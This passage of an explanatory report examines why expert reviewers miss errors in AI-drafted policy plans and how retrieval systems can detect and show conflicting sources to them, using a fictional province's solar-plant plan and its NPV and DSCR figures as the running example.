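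A reviewer of the solar plan can check the explanation "the land register lists the site as vacant, see entry 214" in two minutes. Three paragraphs about why the site has a low flood risk may be harder to check than the original flood study, yet still leave the reviewer feeling well informed. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

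*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a well-known experiment on professionals and LLMs, shows how expert review can go wrong. It tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

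The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants had to decide which of a company's three brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong brand, but the interviews contained the details needed to correct it. Without AI, about 84% of the consultants chose correctly. This fell to 70% among those given only GPT-4, and to 60% among those also given a short introduction to using it. Graders still thought the consultants with AI wrote better recommendations, even when they chose the wrong brand.

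A current model would probably solve that case. But the consultants could not reliably tell which tasks the model did badly, and a planning office has the same difficulty with newer models. The spreadsheet and the interviews also resemble the province's evidence, where the register lists the pasture as vacant and a herder would disagree.

### Time and effort

Reviewers skip checks more often when they have a lot to think about at once. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies government algorithms, says in Hindi (2025), *Green*, that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists time pressure, overload and lack of expertise as conditions in which users accept false output.

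If an 80-page plan contains 300 checkable statements and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours. A reviewer with four hours can check 24 of them, or 8%. Reviewers in that position trust the rest because they lack time, not because they are lazy, and a warning about automation bias wouldn't give them more time.

Objecting to a statement can also create more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct every error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report them. An engineer who questions the cost of the grid connection may have to write to the grid company, wait three weeks and explain the delay to the minister. *Bias in the Loop* also found that participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors.

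### Skills that fade

Reviewers can lose skill if AI does most of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

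Fourie and colleagues warn that policymakers' analytical and drafting abilities may weaken in a similar way, individually and across an institution. They offer no experiment on policymakers, but the mechanism is plausible. A junior planner who only corrects AI drafts never builds a cost estimate from suppliers' quotations, so they may not notice that a quotation for transformers excludes delivery.

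A planning office needs to keep the skills its reviewers use to notice when the system is wrong. Losing some other skills is harmless. For example, few planners can calculate a net present value by hand, but spreadsheets do it for them.

### What the draft leaves out

Omissions in a plan are harder to catch than false statements, because nothing in the text prompts the reviewer to think of what is missing.

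Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, including the ignition system, that share should have risen to about 47%, but people who saw the shorter diagram put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

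Suppose the solar plan budgets $0.8 million a year for operating costs but leaves out the cost of replacing the inverters, the devices that convert the panels' current for the grid. Inverters usually wear out long before the panels do. If new ones cost $3 million in year 13 and are paid for from that year's income, the plant's available cash falls from $4.456 million to $1.456 million. With the 5% loan, the DSCR for that year would be 0.43. A reviewer could confirm every figure in the plan and still approve it without noticing that the plant couldn't pay its lenders in full that year.

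The errors in Biro and colleagues' experiment included potentially harmful omissions as well as false statements. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the omissions were not obviously harder to catch. But four errors are too few for a comparison, and the physicians had the patient's message to show what the reply should cover, which a planner does not. Omissions are also common in real drafts. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations in which AI-drafted replies often skipped follow-up questions. An AI-drafted plan might similarly fail to ask who uses the land in spring.

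### Do the older findings hold for LLMs?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that approximates the situation of a well-prepared reviewer. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

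Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training doesn't prevent automation bias. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much harm the errors did. Part of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping one group, and the rest from bad advice misleading the other. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it.

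Other experiments cast doubt on whether people trust a machine more than they would trust a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide about teachers' jobs, and received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

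In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, whose 1,345 participants were civil servants, although it is often described as a finding about officials. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more careful because of a recent Dutch scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases.

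In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This is reassuring if the officers' judgement is good. But in the province, an energy official who has wanted a solar plant for ten years may check an AI-generated plan much more thoroughly if it recommends against the plant than if it recommends building it.

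The newer experiments therefore support the older finding that qualified people accept wrong output from a machine. They are weaker evidence that this is specific to machine output. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same flawed plan and tell half that a colleague wrote it and half that an AI did.

### Green's argument against human oversight

Green draws a political conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued as follows:

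1. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies ask of them.
2. The policies nevertheless make flawed or controversial systems seem acceptable, because a person has the last word.
3. When a system does harm, its vendor and the agency using it can shift the blame to that person.

Suppose a company sells the province a planning system that often gets land use wrong. The company answers every complaint by saying that a qualified engineer reviews each plan, but the energy office gives that engineer only four hours per plan. If an access road in one of the plans then floods 30 houses, the engineer takes the blame, while the people who bought the system and set the time limit have followed the rules. The oversight requirement may also have helped the company win the contract.

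Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts only against badly designed review. An engineer with two weeks, access to the grid company's records and the power to stop the plan is much more likely to catch errors than one with four hours. Abolishing the review would also leave the flawed system in place, with nobody to catch even the obvious mistakes.

Green would accept human oversight if, before adopting an algorithm, an agency justified its use, showed evidence that the proposed oversight works, and put both to public review. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Green would make the province test the review before using the planning system, while his opponents would let it start now and improve the review with experience.

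A fair test would give four groups the same planning cases, with known errors in the AI-generated plans. The first group would use the AI plans without review, the second would give them the usual hurried review, the third would give them a well-designed review, and the fourth would be experts planning without AI. If the well-designed review stopped most of the serious errors, at a realistic error rate and without blocking many sound plans, the reply to Green would be right about what reviewers can do. If it did little better than the hurried review, Green's first claim would hold.

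That test would leave his other two claims open. To assess the second, researchers would need to know whether agencies bought systems with known faults because a person would review the output. For the third, they could follow failed projects and record who paid and who lost their job. They would also have to establish how much time and what powers the reviewers had in practice. South African departments suspended four officials over invented references. The suspensions could mean that the officials neglected their work, or that they took the blame for a process that gave nobody time to check.

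The experiments on physicians make Green's first claim quite convincing for hurried review, but we can infer little from them about review with enough time and access to evidence. The province should therefore not count an engineer's signature as a safeguard until it has tested which errors the engineer can catch.

### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. Psychologists call this under-reliance or disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it. An engineer who has investigated five false voltage warnings may ignore a sixth that is real.

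In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 US physicians on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access evidently didn't get the full benefit of the model, perhaps because they dismissed correct suggestions or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

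Whether review raises accuracy depends on both kinds of mistake. Let a be the share of the AI's answers that are correct, h the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and s the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises the number of correct answers only if

(1 − a) × h > a × s.

Ten of the AI's 100 recommendations were bad projects. The reviewer stopped six of them but also blocked 13% of the good ones, which lowered overall accuracy. To avoid that, the reviewer could have blocked at most 6.7% of the good projects. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer still stops 60% of the bad projects, that limit falls to 0.6%.

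This helps explain the results of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Because the experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, most tested systems that only classified or predicted, and they don't show how well a planner would work with a current LLM.

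Judging reviewers only by the errors they catch would reward those who object to everything and hide the time their unnecessary queries take. Suppose a plan has 190 true statements and ten false ones. One reviewer questions nine of the false statements and 76 of the true ones. Another questions seven of the false and ten of the true. If each unnecessary query takes three hours to resolve, the first reviewer wastes 228 hours and the second 30. Catching two more errors may justify the extra 198 hours if one of them concerns a flood, but probably not if both are misspelled supplier names.

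LLM output makes such counting harder. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A reviewer who accepts a cost estimate that is right in total but wrong about the transformer has relied on the AI both correctly and incorrectly.

### From short tests to weeks of review

None of these experiments had a team of planners review an AI-generated plan over several weeks. The laboratory results show what can go wrong in such a review, but not how often. A planning office shouldn't conclude from Biro and colleagues that its engineers will miss two thirds of the errors.

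Planning reviewers have some advantages over a physician sending a simulated message. They can phone the grid company, visit the site and return to a doubtful figure the next morning. They will also have to work with the result, which may make them more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

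Other differences could make the problem worse. Biro and colleagues put errors into 22% of their drafts, and the researchers in the Pakistan study put them into half of the flawed group's cases. A good AI system will make errors less often, so its reviewers may look less carefully. A plan also develops while people review it. If the office accepts the wrong site in the first week, it may pay for drilling there in the third, and by the sixth the drilling results will look like evidence for the site. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns of the same sequence when AI agents carry out a task, evaluate the result and plan again.

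A team helps most if its members read the plan separately. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. If three of them, picked at random, had checked the same draft separately, all three would have missed a given error 25% to 40% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% for one physician. In an office, however, the economist usually sees the engineer's approval before reading the plan and may leave the checking to others, as the approvers of South Africa's draft may have done.

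## How can a system show reviewers that its data conflict?

A reviewer is more likely to question a figure if a different figure for the same thing appears next to it. An AI system that drafts a plan has often read both figures but usually includes only one.

Suppose the province's archive holds a regional solar map implying that the plant would run at 20% of its maximum output, and a year of site measurements implying 16%. If the system uses 20%, the NPV at a 5% discount rate is +$12.8 million. At 16%, the plant would produce 70,080 MWh and leave $3.405 million a year before financing, and the NPV would be about −$2.0 million. The system could also average the two figures to get 18%, which gives an NPV of +$5.4 million.

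Any of these choices would produce a paragraph with only one number. The reviewer would never learn that the map and the instruments disagree, even though a solar engineer might find the reason in an afternoon.

Averaging is sometimes right, as when two good instruments in the same field give 19.9% and 20.1% and the difference is probably noise. In this example, too, +$5.4 million would be the correct expected value if 20% and 16% were equally likely, but reporting only that figure would hide an even chance of losing money.

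### Five kinds of disagreement

Sources disagree for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relations between search results into five types and defines a suitable response to each. The examples below come from the fictional province.

| Type | Recommended response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Give a plain answer | "50 MW" and "about 50 megawatts" |
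| Complementary information | Combine the answers | The permit takes 60 days by law and 140 in practice |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Present both sides neutrally | The map implies 20% and the measurements 16% |
| Outdated information | Use the newer source, and perhaps mention the older one | The bridge could carry 80 tonnes before the flood and 15 since |
| Misinformation | Ignore the false source | A typing error gives the plant a life of 52 years instead of 25 |

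Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Two annotators separately labelled the type of conflict for each question and resolved their disagreements, and a third checked the result. The five LLMs tested identified the right type for 53% to 65% of the questions.

The models' ordinary answers followed the recommended response 59% to 68% of the time. Giving them the correct type raised this by 24 percentage points on average. The models could evidently write a suitable answer but often failed to identify which kind was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, presented conflicting opinions properly in 36% of cases without the type and in 88% when given it.

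Two of the recommended responses, those for outdated and for false sources, are risky in planning. In both cases, the system is supposed to use the better source and need not mention the other. That suits someone who asks when a television series came out, but a planning reviewer should still be able to see the rejected figure, because the system may have rejected the wrong one.

Newer models are better at naming the type of conflict, but not by much. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on 406 of the questions for *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the original test. They did not test the largest current models, which may do better. Human reviewers don't always agree on the type either. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025)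 reports that they chose the same type for 83% of the examples in one dataset and 95% in another.

### Noticing a conflict and admitting it

Noticing that sources disagree is easier than explaining why. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that splits a text into single claims and compares each claim with every document separately. It reports a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. Older checks accept a claim as soon as any document supports it, so they would accept the 20% figure based on the map without checking the measurements.

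In 2,293 test cases, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the test data, so its actual performance is probably somewhat better than these figures.

They also used the method to grade LLMs' answers to 100 questions whose sources disagreed. Depending on the model and its instructions, 50% to 56% of the claims in the answers did not account for a contradiction in the sources. Instructions to give a balanced answer hardly changed this, and one model did slightly worse with the strongest version. A planning office therefore needs a separate check for contradictions and shouldn't rely on adding "mention any disagreements" to its prompt.

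A full check could have seven steps:

1. Extract each claim with its source and date.
2. Convert the claims to the same units, places and definitions.
3. Detect disagreements.
4. Classify their causes.
5. Test whether each disagreement would change the recommendation.
6. Resolve it or escalate it to a named person, and record the decision.
7. Show the reviewer both values and where they came from.

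### Extracting and aligning the figures

For the map's 20%, the system should store the exact passage, the document, its author, the date of the underlying data and any earlier document the figure came from. The publication date alone can mislead, because a 2026 report may repeat measurements from 2009.

Tsironis, Medrano-García and Guillén-Gosálbez (2026), in *LCAi*, built a planning tool that keeps such a record. Their example is a plan to halve diesel use in Italian apple production by 2030 with the help of hydrogen. The tool searches academic abstracts, company profiles, EU project descriptions and social media comments separately, so that positive company profiles don't displace a sceptical abstract from the results. It stores the answers with their source numbers in a ledger and then writes the plan from the ledger alone.

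In the final step, the LLM must either resolve conflicts between the groups of sources or highlight them. For the solar plan, it would be safer for the LLM to highlight every conflict that matters, because if it can choose, it may resolve one that needed an engineer's judgement. The tool is a proof of concept, and the LLM rates the quality of its own evidence.

Some apparent conflicts disappear once the definitions match. Developers often install more panels than the grid connection can carry, because panels rarely reach their rated output. If the plant had 62.5 MW of panels behind a 50 MW connection, 16% of the panels' capacity and 20% of the connection's capacity would be the same amount of electricity:

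62.5 × 0.16 = 50 × 0.20 = 10 MW on average.

The system should therefore convert both figures to MWh a year before it compares them. It should also put costs on a common basis, either with or without the grid connection, and interest rates likewise, either with or without inflation. For the rest of the example, both percentages refer to the 50 MW connection, so the conflict is real.

### Detecting and classifying the conflict

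Comparing documents in pairs is manageable for a short list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Five documents make 10 pairs, and 40 make 780. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since Gemini 3.8 Flash classified conflicts for $3.65 per thousand questions in Khatri and colleagues' test. They also tested 11 cheaper "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Gemini answered the quarter of questions on which each model was least confident. Eight of these combinations did about as well as Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

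*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls a conflict inferential if it emerges only when several pieces of evidence are combined. Suppose a grid report lists room for 80 MW of new plants at a substation, and a letter promises 45 MW of that to a wind farm. A claim that the substation has room for another 50 MW is consistent with either document alone, but together they leave only 35 MW. To find this conflict, the system has to add up the promises and compare the total with the capacity.

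The system then looks for a cause of the conflict. The map may average sunny hills with a foggy valley, or the year of measurements may have been unusually cloudy. Ordinary software should compare the dates, because Khatri and colleagues found that publication dates did not measurably affect the decision models' classifications. An LLM can suggest which explanation fits, but the suggestion is a hypothesis until someone checks the weather records.

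### Would it change the recommendation?

A conflict is material if the recommendation depends on which value is used. The simplest test is to repeat the calculation with each value. At a 5% discount rate, the solar plant breaks even at about 16.5% of its maximum output. One of the two figures is above that and the other is below it, so a person must look at the conflict.

Suppose two other documents give the province's population as 812,000 and 820,000, a difference of 1%. The plan mentions the population only in its introduction, so the difference doesn't affect any results. The system logs it without alerting reviewers.

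The DSCR should be tested as well as the NPV. If the bank requires a DSCR of 1.30 on the 5% loan, the plant needs an output of at least 19.7%. If one source gives 20% and another 19%, the NPV is well above zero either way, but the province could lose its loan at the lower figure. At 16%, the DSCR is 1.01, so almost any bad year would mean a missed payment.

Whether the conflict changes the decision also depends on the other assumptions. At a 10% discount rate, the NPV is −$9.6 million with the map's figure and −$19.1 million with the measured one, so the plant is a bad investment either way. A system that tested the conflict only at 10% would log it and take no further action. If the province later found a loan at 5%, people might forget to test it again.

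Conflicts that are harmless separately can matter together:

| Change to the plan | NPV at 5% |
|---|---|
| None | +$12.8 million |
| Output of 18% instead of 20% | +$5.4 million |
| Cost of $54 million instead of $50 million | +$8.8 million |
| Operating costs of $1.0 million a year instead of $0.8 million | +$10.0 million |
| All three | −$1.4 million |

The system should therefore test combinations as well as single conflicts, particularly the combination of all the less favourable values.

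The calculation can't find every material conflict. If the land register lists the site as vacant but a herder's letter describes grazing goats there every spring, the conflict doesn't change any figure in the NPV formula. The office needs a list of subjects, such as land rights, safety and legal powers, on which a person reviews any conflict.

The same calculation gives a rough value for finding out which figure is right. If 20% and 16% are equally likely, building the plant without checking has an expected NPV of +$5.4 million. If the province could find out first and drop the plant at 16%, the expected value would be half of $12.8 million, or $6.4 million. The province could therefore justify spending up to $1.0 million to find out, including the cost of any delay, and an engineer's afternoon would clearly cost less than that.

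### What the reviewer should see

The system can resolve a conflict by itself if the cause is clear and the effect is small. For example, it could correct a supplier's misspelled name from the company register. It should escalate the rest, which means it has to recognise when its documents don't justify an answer. Mishra and colleagues trained four LLMs to judge each document, name the type of conflict and then answer or refuse. The models' score for refusing at the right time, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. These were fairly small and old models, so the result mainly shows that models can be trained to do this.

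When a conflict has been resolved, the record should contain both values, which one was chosen and why, the version of the system, and who approved the choice, if anyone did. If the publisher of the solar map corrects it in 2027, the office can find every plan that used the uncorrected map.

For the sunshine conflict, the screen could show this:

| | Regional map | Site measurements |
|---|---|---|
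| Output | 20% | 16% |
| Electricity per year | 87,600 MWh | 70,080 MWh |
| Origin | Satellite data, 2005–2015 | Instruments on the site, 2025 |
| NPV at 5% | +$12.8 million | −$2.0 million |
| DSCR with the 5% loan | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Open question | Does the map include the valley's morning fog? | Was 2025 unusually cloudy? |

The system should show both conflicting values at the same time, so that reviewers are less likely to anchor on the first one they see. It may also state which source it rates as better and why. If one value is a typing error, the system shouldn't imply that both have equal merit by giving them equal columns.

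In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) experimentally removed the conflict notes from their system's answers. The share of correct answers fell by only 1.3 points, but an LLM's rating of the answers' transparency fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. Developers who measure only correct answers may therefore be tempted to leave the notes out, although reviewers need them.

### Combining evidence without losing the conflict

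Some systems also calculate how strongly to believe each value. One method, Dempster–Shafer theory, lets a system assign part of the belief from a source to "unknown" instead of dividing all of it between the possible answers.

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) used a small LLM to score how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. With two candidates, the total is the sum of their scores plus 2. The belief in a candidate is its score divided by this total, and the unknown part is 2 divided by the total. If the map's passage scores 8 for an output of 20% and 0 for 16%, the total is 10, so the belief in 20% is 0.8 and the unknown part is 0.2.

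Suppose the passage about the measurements gives 0.7 to 16% and leaves 0.3 unknown. Multiplying the beliefs gives four parts:

| | Measurements: 16% (0.7) | Measurements: unknown (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Map: 20% (0.8) | 0.56 conflict | 0.24 for 20% |
| Map: unknown (0.2) | 0.14 for 16% | 0.06 unknown |

More than half of the total is conflict, and the rules for combining evidence treat it differently. Dempster's rule discards the 0.56 and divides everything else by the remaining 0.44. Yager's rule adds all 0.56 to "unknown". By default, EvidentialRAG adds 60% of the conflict to "unknown" and splits the rest between the two answers in the ratio 0.24 to 0.14.

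| Rule | 20% | 16% | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| EvidentialRAG | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Yager | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

EvidentialRAG answers directly if "unknown" is below 0.35, explains the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer at 0.65 or above. The reviewer would therefore learn about the conflict if the system used its own rule or Yager's. With Dempster's rule, the same thresholds would produce the direct answer "20%", with no mention of the conflict.

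Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG on questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence. It made an unsupported or contradicted claim in 34.8% of its answers, compared with 45.3% for the best competing system and 68.4% for ordinary RAG. It properly acknowledged the disagreement in 51.2% of the conflicts, compared with 35.2% and 12.1% for the other two. EvidentialRAG did about as badly as the best competitor when Dempster's rule replaced its default rule, but Yager's rule worked almost as well as the default. Keeping the conflict therefore seems to matter more than exactly how much of it is kept.

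Even the best version failed to present nearly half of the conflicts properly. It also treats all passages as equally reliable. The score depends on how clearly a passage supports a figure, so a confidently worded sales brochure could outscore a cautiously worded measurement report.

### Systems that choose a source

ConflictRAG, which Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, is meant to settle factual conflicts as well as find them. A small classifier compares pairs of documents and passes the uncertain pairs to an LLM. This method found 85.6% of the conflicts in a test set. Sending every pair to the LLM would have raised the share of correctly classified pairs from 90.8% to 95.1%. It would also have raised the cost of 5,000 pairs from about $13 to $34, an increase worth paying when the decision concerns a $50 million power plant.

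ConflictRAG then scores each source for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. It picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% for an LLM choosing directly. It gives the most weight to the criteria on which the sources differ most, but a large difference in authority doesn't show that the more authoritative source is right about this valley.

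In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) deal mainly with conflicts between a retrieved document and what the model learned in training. Their method, TCR, measures whether the document is on topic, whether it is factually consistent with the question, and whether the model seems able to answer without it. They suggest trusting the model's memory if the third measure exceeds 0.7. This could do harm in the province, because a model that learned 20% as a typical figure in training might pass that threshold and override the site measurements.

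It is also hard to tell how well TCR resists misleading documents. According to the abstract, such documents overrode correct knowledge 29.3 points less often with TCR, but in the results table the same measure rises from 19.5 to 61.9 for one model.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives a more general reason to distrust fixed rules. In its tests, the measured disagreement between a model and a document was the same whether the model was right or wrong. To choose between them, a system needs an estimate of how often documents are right in its particular setting, and evidence that distinguishes cases where the model is right from cases where the document is. The paper recommends an answer that states both versions and then commits to one. A planning office could estimate how often its documents are right by recording which source turned out to be right each time an engineer settled a conflict.

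### A fixed rule for escalation

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya leave more of the choice to people in *Policy-as-Skill* (2026). Their system packages each policy with the evidence it requires, the conditions that trigger human review and the details to record. They tested it in September 2026 on 600 invented cases, 150 of which involved conflicting policies.

A fixed escalation rule raised the system's accuracy on the 150 conflict cases from 41% to 100%, but "needs review" was the right answer to all of them, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. The same rule lowered accuracy on risk classification from 71% to 47%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sensibly conclude that such rules should apply only where a policy is explicit.

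The overall score for sending the right cases to a person has a similar problem. The best version reached an F1 of 0.855, where F1 combines the share of necessary reviews that the system requested with the share of its requests that were necessary. But a system that sent every case to a person would have scored 0.860, because 453 of the 600 cases needed review.

People took part in most of these tests, but mainly to check labels and grades.

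| System | What people did |
|---|---|
| EvidentialRAG | Two annotators labelled 200 answers |
| ConflictRAG | People checked samples of the test data and of an LLM's grades |
| TCR | Annotators labelled 300 questions, and the system's conflict scores correlated with their labels at 0.69 |
| Mishra and colleagues' models | Four reviewers checked the grading of 350 answers |
| Policy-as-Skill | One expert prepared the correct answers, and nobody reviewed the output |

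None of the five tests measured whether conflict warnings reduce reviewers' mistakes. Reviewers could ignore these warnings, as they ignore other good advice.

### Conflicts the system misses

If a plan's sources conflict in 20 places and the system has a 90% chance of finding each conflict, it will miss two on average. If the misses are independent, it has only a 12% chance of finding all 20. An empty list of warnings is therefore weak evidence that the sources agree.

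A system can also miss a conflict because its search leaves out one of the conflicting documents. EvidentialRAG and ConflictRAG both compare only the five documents that seem most relevant to a question. If the site measurements rank sixth, neither system can find their conflict with the map. The planning office should have the system search the whole archive for other values of the figures that determine whether the plant is worth building.

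### Too many warnings

False alarms were rare in Liu and colleagues' test partly because more than half of the cases contained a conflict. Most claims in a real plan probably won't contain one. Suppose 15 of 300 claims are in conflict. The method would find 13 or 14 of them. It raised false alarms in 2.3% of the test cases without a conflict. At that rate, it would raise six or seven here, so about a third of the warnings would be false. The false-alarm rate was 16% on disputed questions, although that figure comes from only 79 cases. At that higher rate, the reviewer would get about 47 false alarms.

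The materiality test removes many of these. Grouping helps too. The disagreement about sunshine also affects the plant's electricity, income, NPV and DSCR, so a system that warned about each separately would give the engineer five warnings about one question.

Declining to answer more often doesn't always make the answers a system does give more reliable. When Hossain and colleagues lowered EvidentialRAG's thresholds, the system declined to answer 48.5% of the time instead of 39.2%, but the share of answers with unsupported claims rose from 34.8% to 38.2%.

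### Sources that share one error

If three reports give 20% because they all copied the figure from the same map, they are only one piece of evidence against a fourth report that gives 16%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictRAG's consistency criterion can favour a wrong majority in such cases. They found that removing the criterion lowered the system's accuracy by only 2.1 points.

Copies can also distort the fusion of evidence, and the order in which the system reads the documents can determine whether the reviewer gets a warning. Suppose the archive also contains a consultant's report that repeats the map's figure. If EvidentialRAG reads the map, then the report, then the measurements, its formula lowers the belief in 16% from 0.22 to 0.05. "Unknown" is 0.42, so the reviewer at least gets an explanation of the disagreement. If the system reads the report last, "unknown" is 0.19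 and the answer is a plain 20% with no warning.

The system should trace figures to their origins and count origins rather than documents. It could trace them by following references and looking for identical numbers or wording, although it may miss figures copied without a reference.

A system can't detect a conflict if every document repeats the same error. For example, a permit application, a consultant's report and an AI-generated plan may all describe a site as vacant because all three rely on the land register. For a claim this important, the screen should show "one origin: land register, entry 214", even though no document contradicts it.

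## How should expert review be organised?

A note such as "one origin: land register, entry 214" helps only if a reviewer has time to follow it up and the power to stop the plan. The planning office also has to decide what its reviewers check, in what order, and how it will know whether they catch errors. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from medicine and software, where researchers can usually find out quickly whether a reviewer was right. A planning office would have to test the same methods on its own plans.

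### Which claims to check

Suppose a plan contains 200 checkable claims, six of which are wrong. The reviewer has time for 40 claims and recognises 80% of the errors among them. If the reviewer picks the 40 at random, the expected catch is

6 × 40/200 × 0.8 = 0.96,

or about one error. Each wrong claim has a 16% chance of being in the sample and caught, so the chance of catching none is roughly 0.84⁶ = 35%.

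The reviewer does much better by first identifying the claims that drive the decision. If there are 40 of these and they contain four of the six errors, a reviewer with an 80% chance of catching each error will catch 3.2 on average by checking them. The chance of catching none is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. These are also the errors most worth catching, whereas a random sample is as likely to include the province's population as the cost of the grid connection.

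Targeting the decisive claims can catch slightly fewer errors than checking a random sample. A random sample of 40 contains 1.2 of the six errors on average, so this happens if only one error is among the decisive claims. Targeting is usually still the better choice, because an error that doesn't change the recommendation does little harm.

The bigger risk is choosing the wrong 40 claims to review. Reviewers can identify most of the decisive claims using the materiality test for data conflicts and the list of subjects that always need a person. Neither helps them notice what the plan leaves out, so they should write down what a solar plan ought to contain before they read this one.

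Spot checks are useful for detecting widespread errors, as they would have been for South Africa's references. The province's reviewer could also check ten random claims from the other 160. If 40 of those 160 were wrong, the ten checks would catch at least one error about 90% of the time, and the office could send the whole plan back. If only two were wrong, the chance of catching either would be about 10%.

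### A reviewer for each subject

The decisive claims in the solar plan concern engineering, finance and the place, and few people know all three well. Experience seems to protect reviewers at least partly from bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

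*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a larger and less reassuring experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

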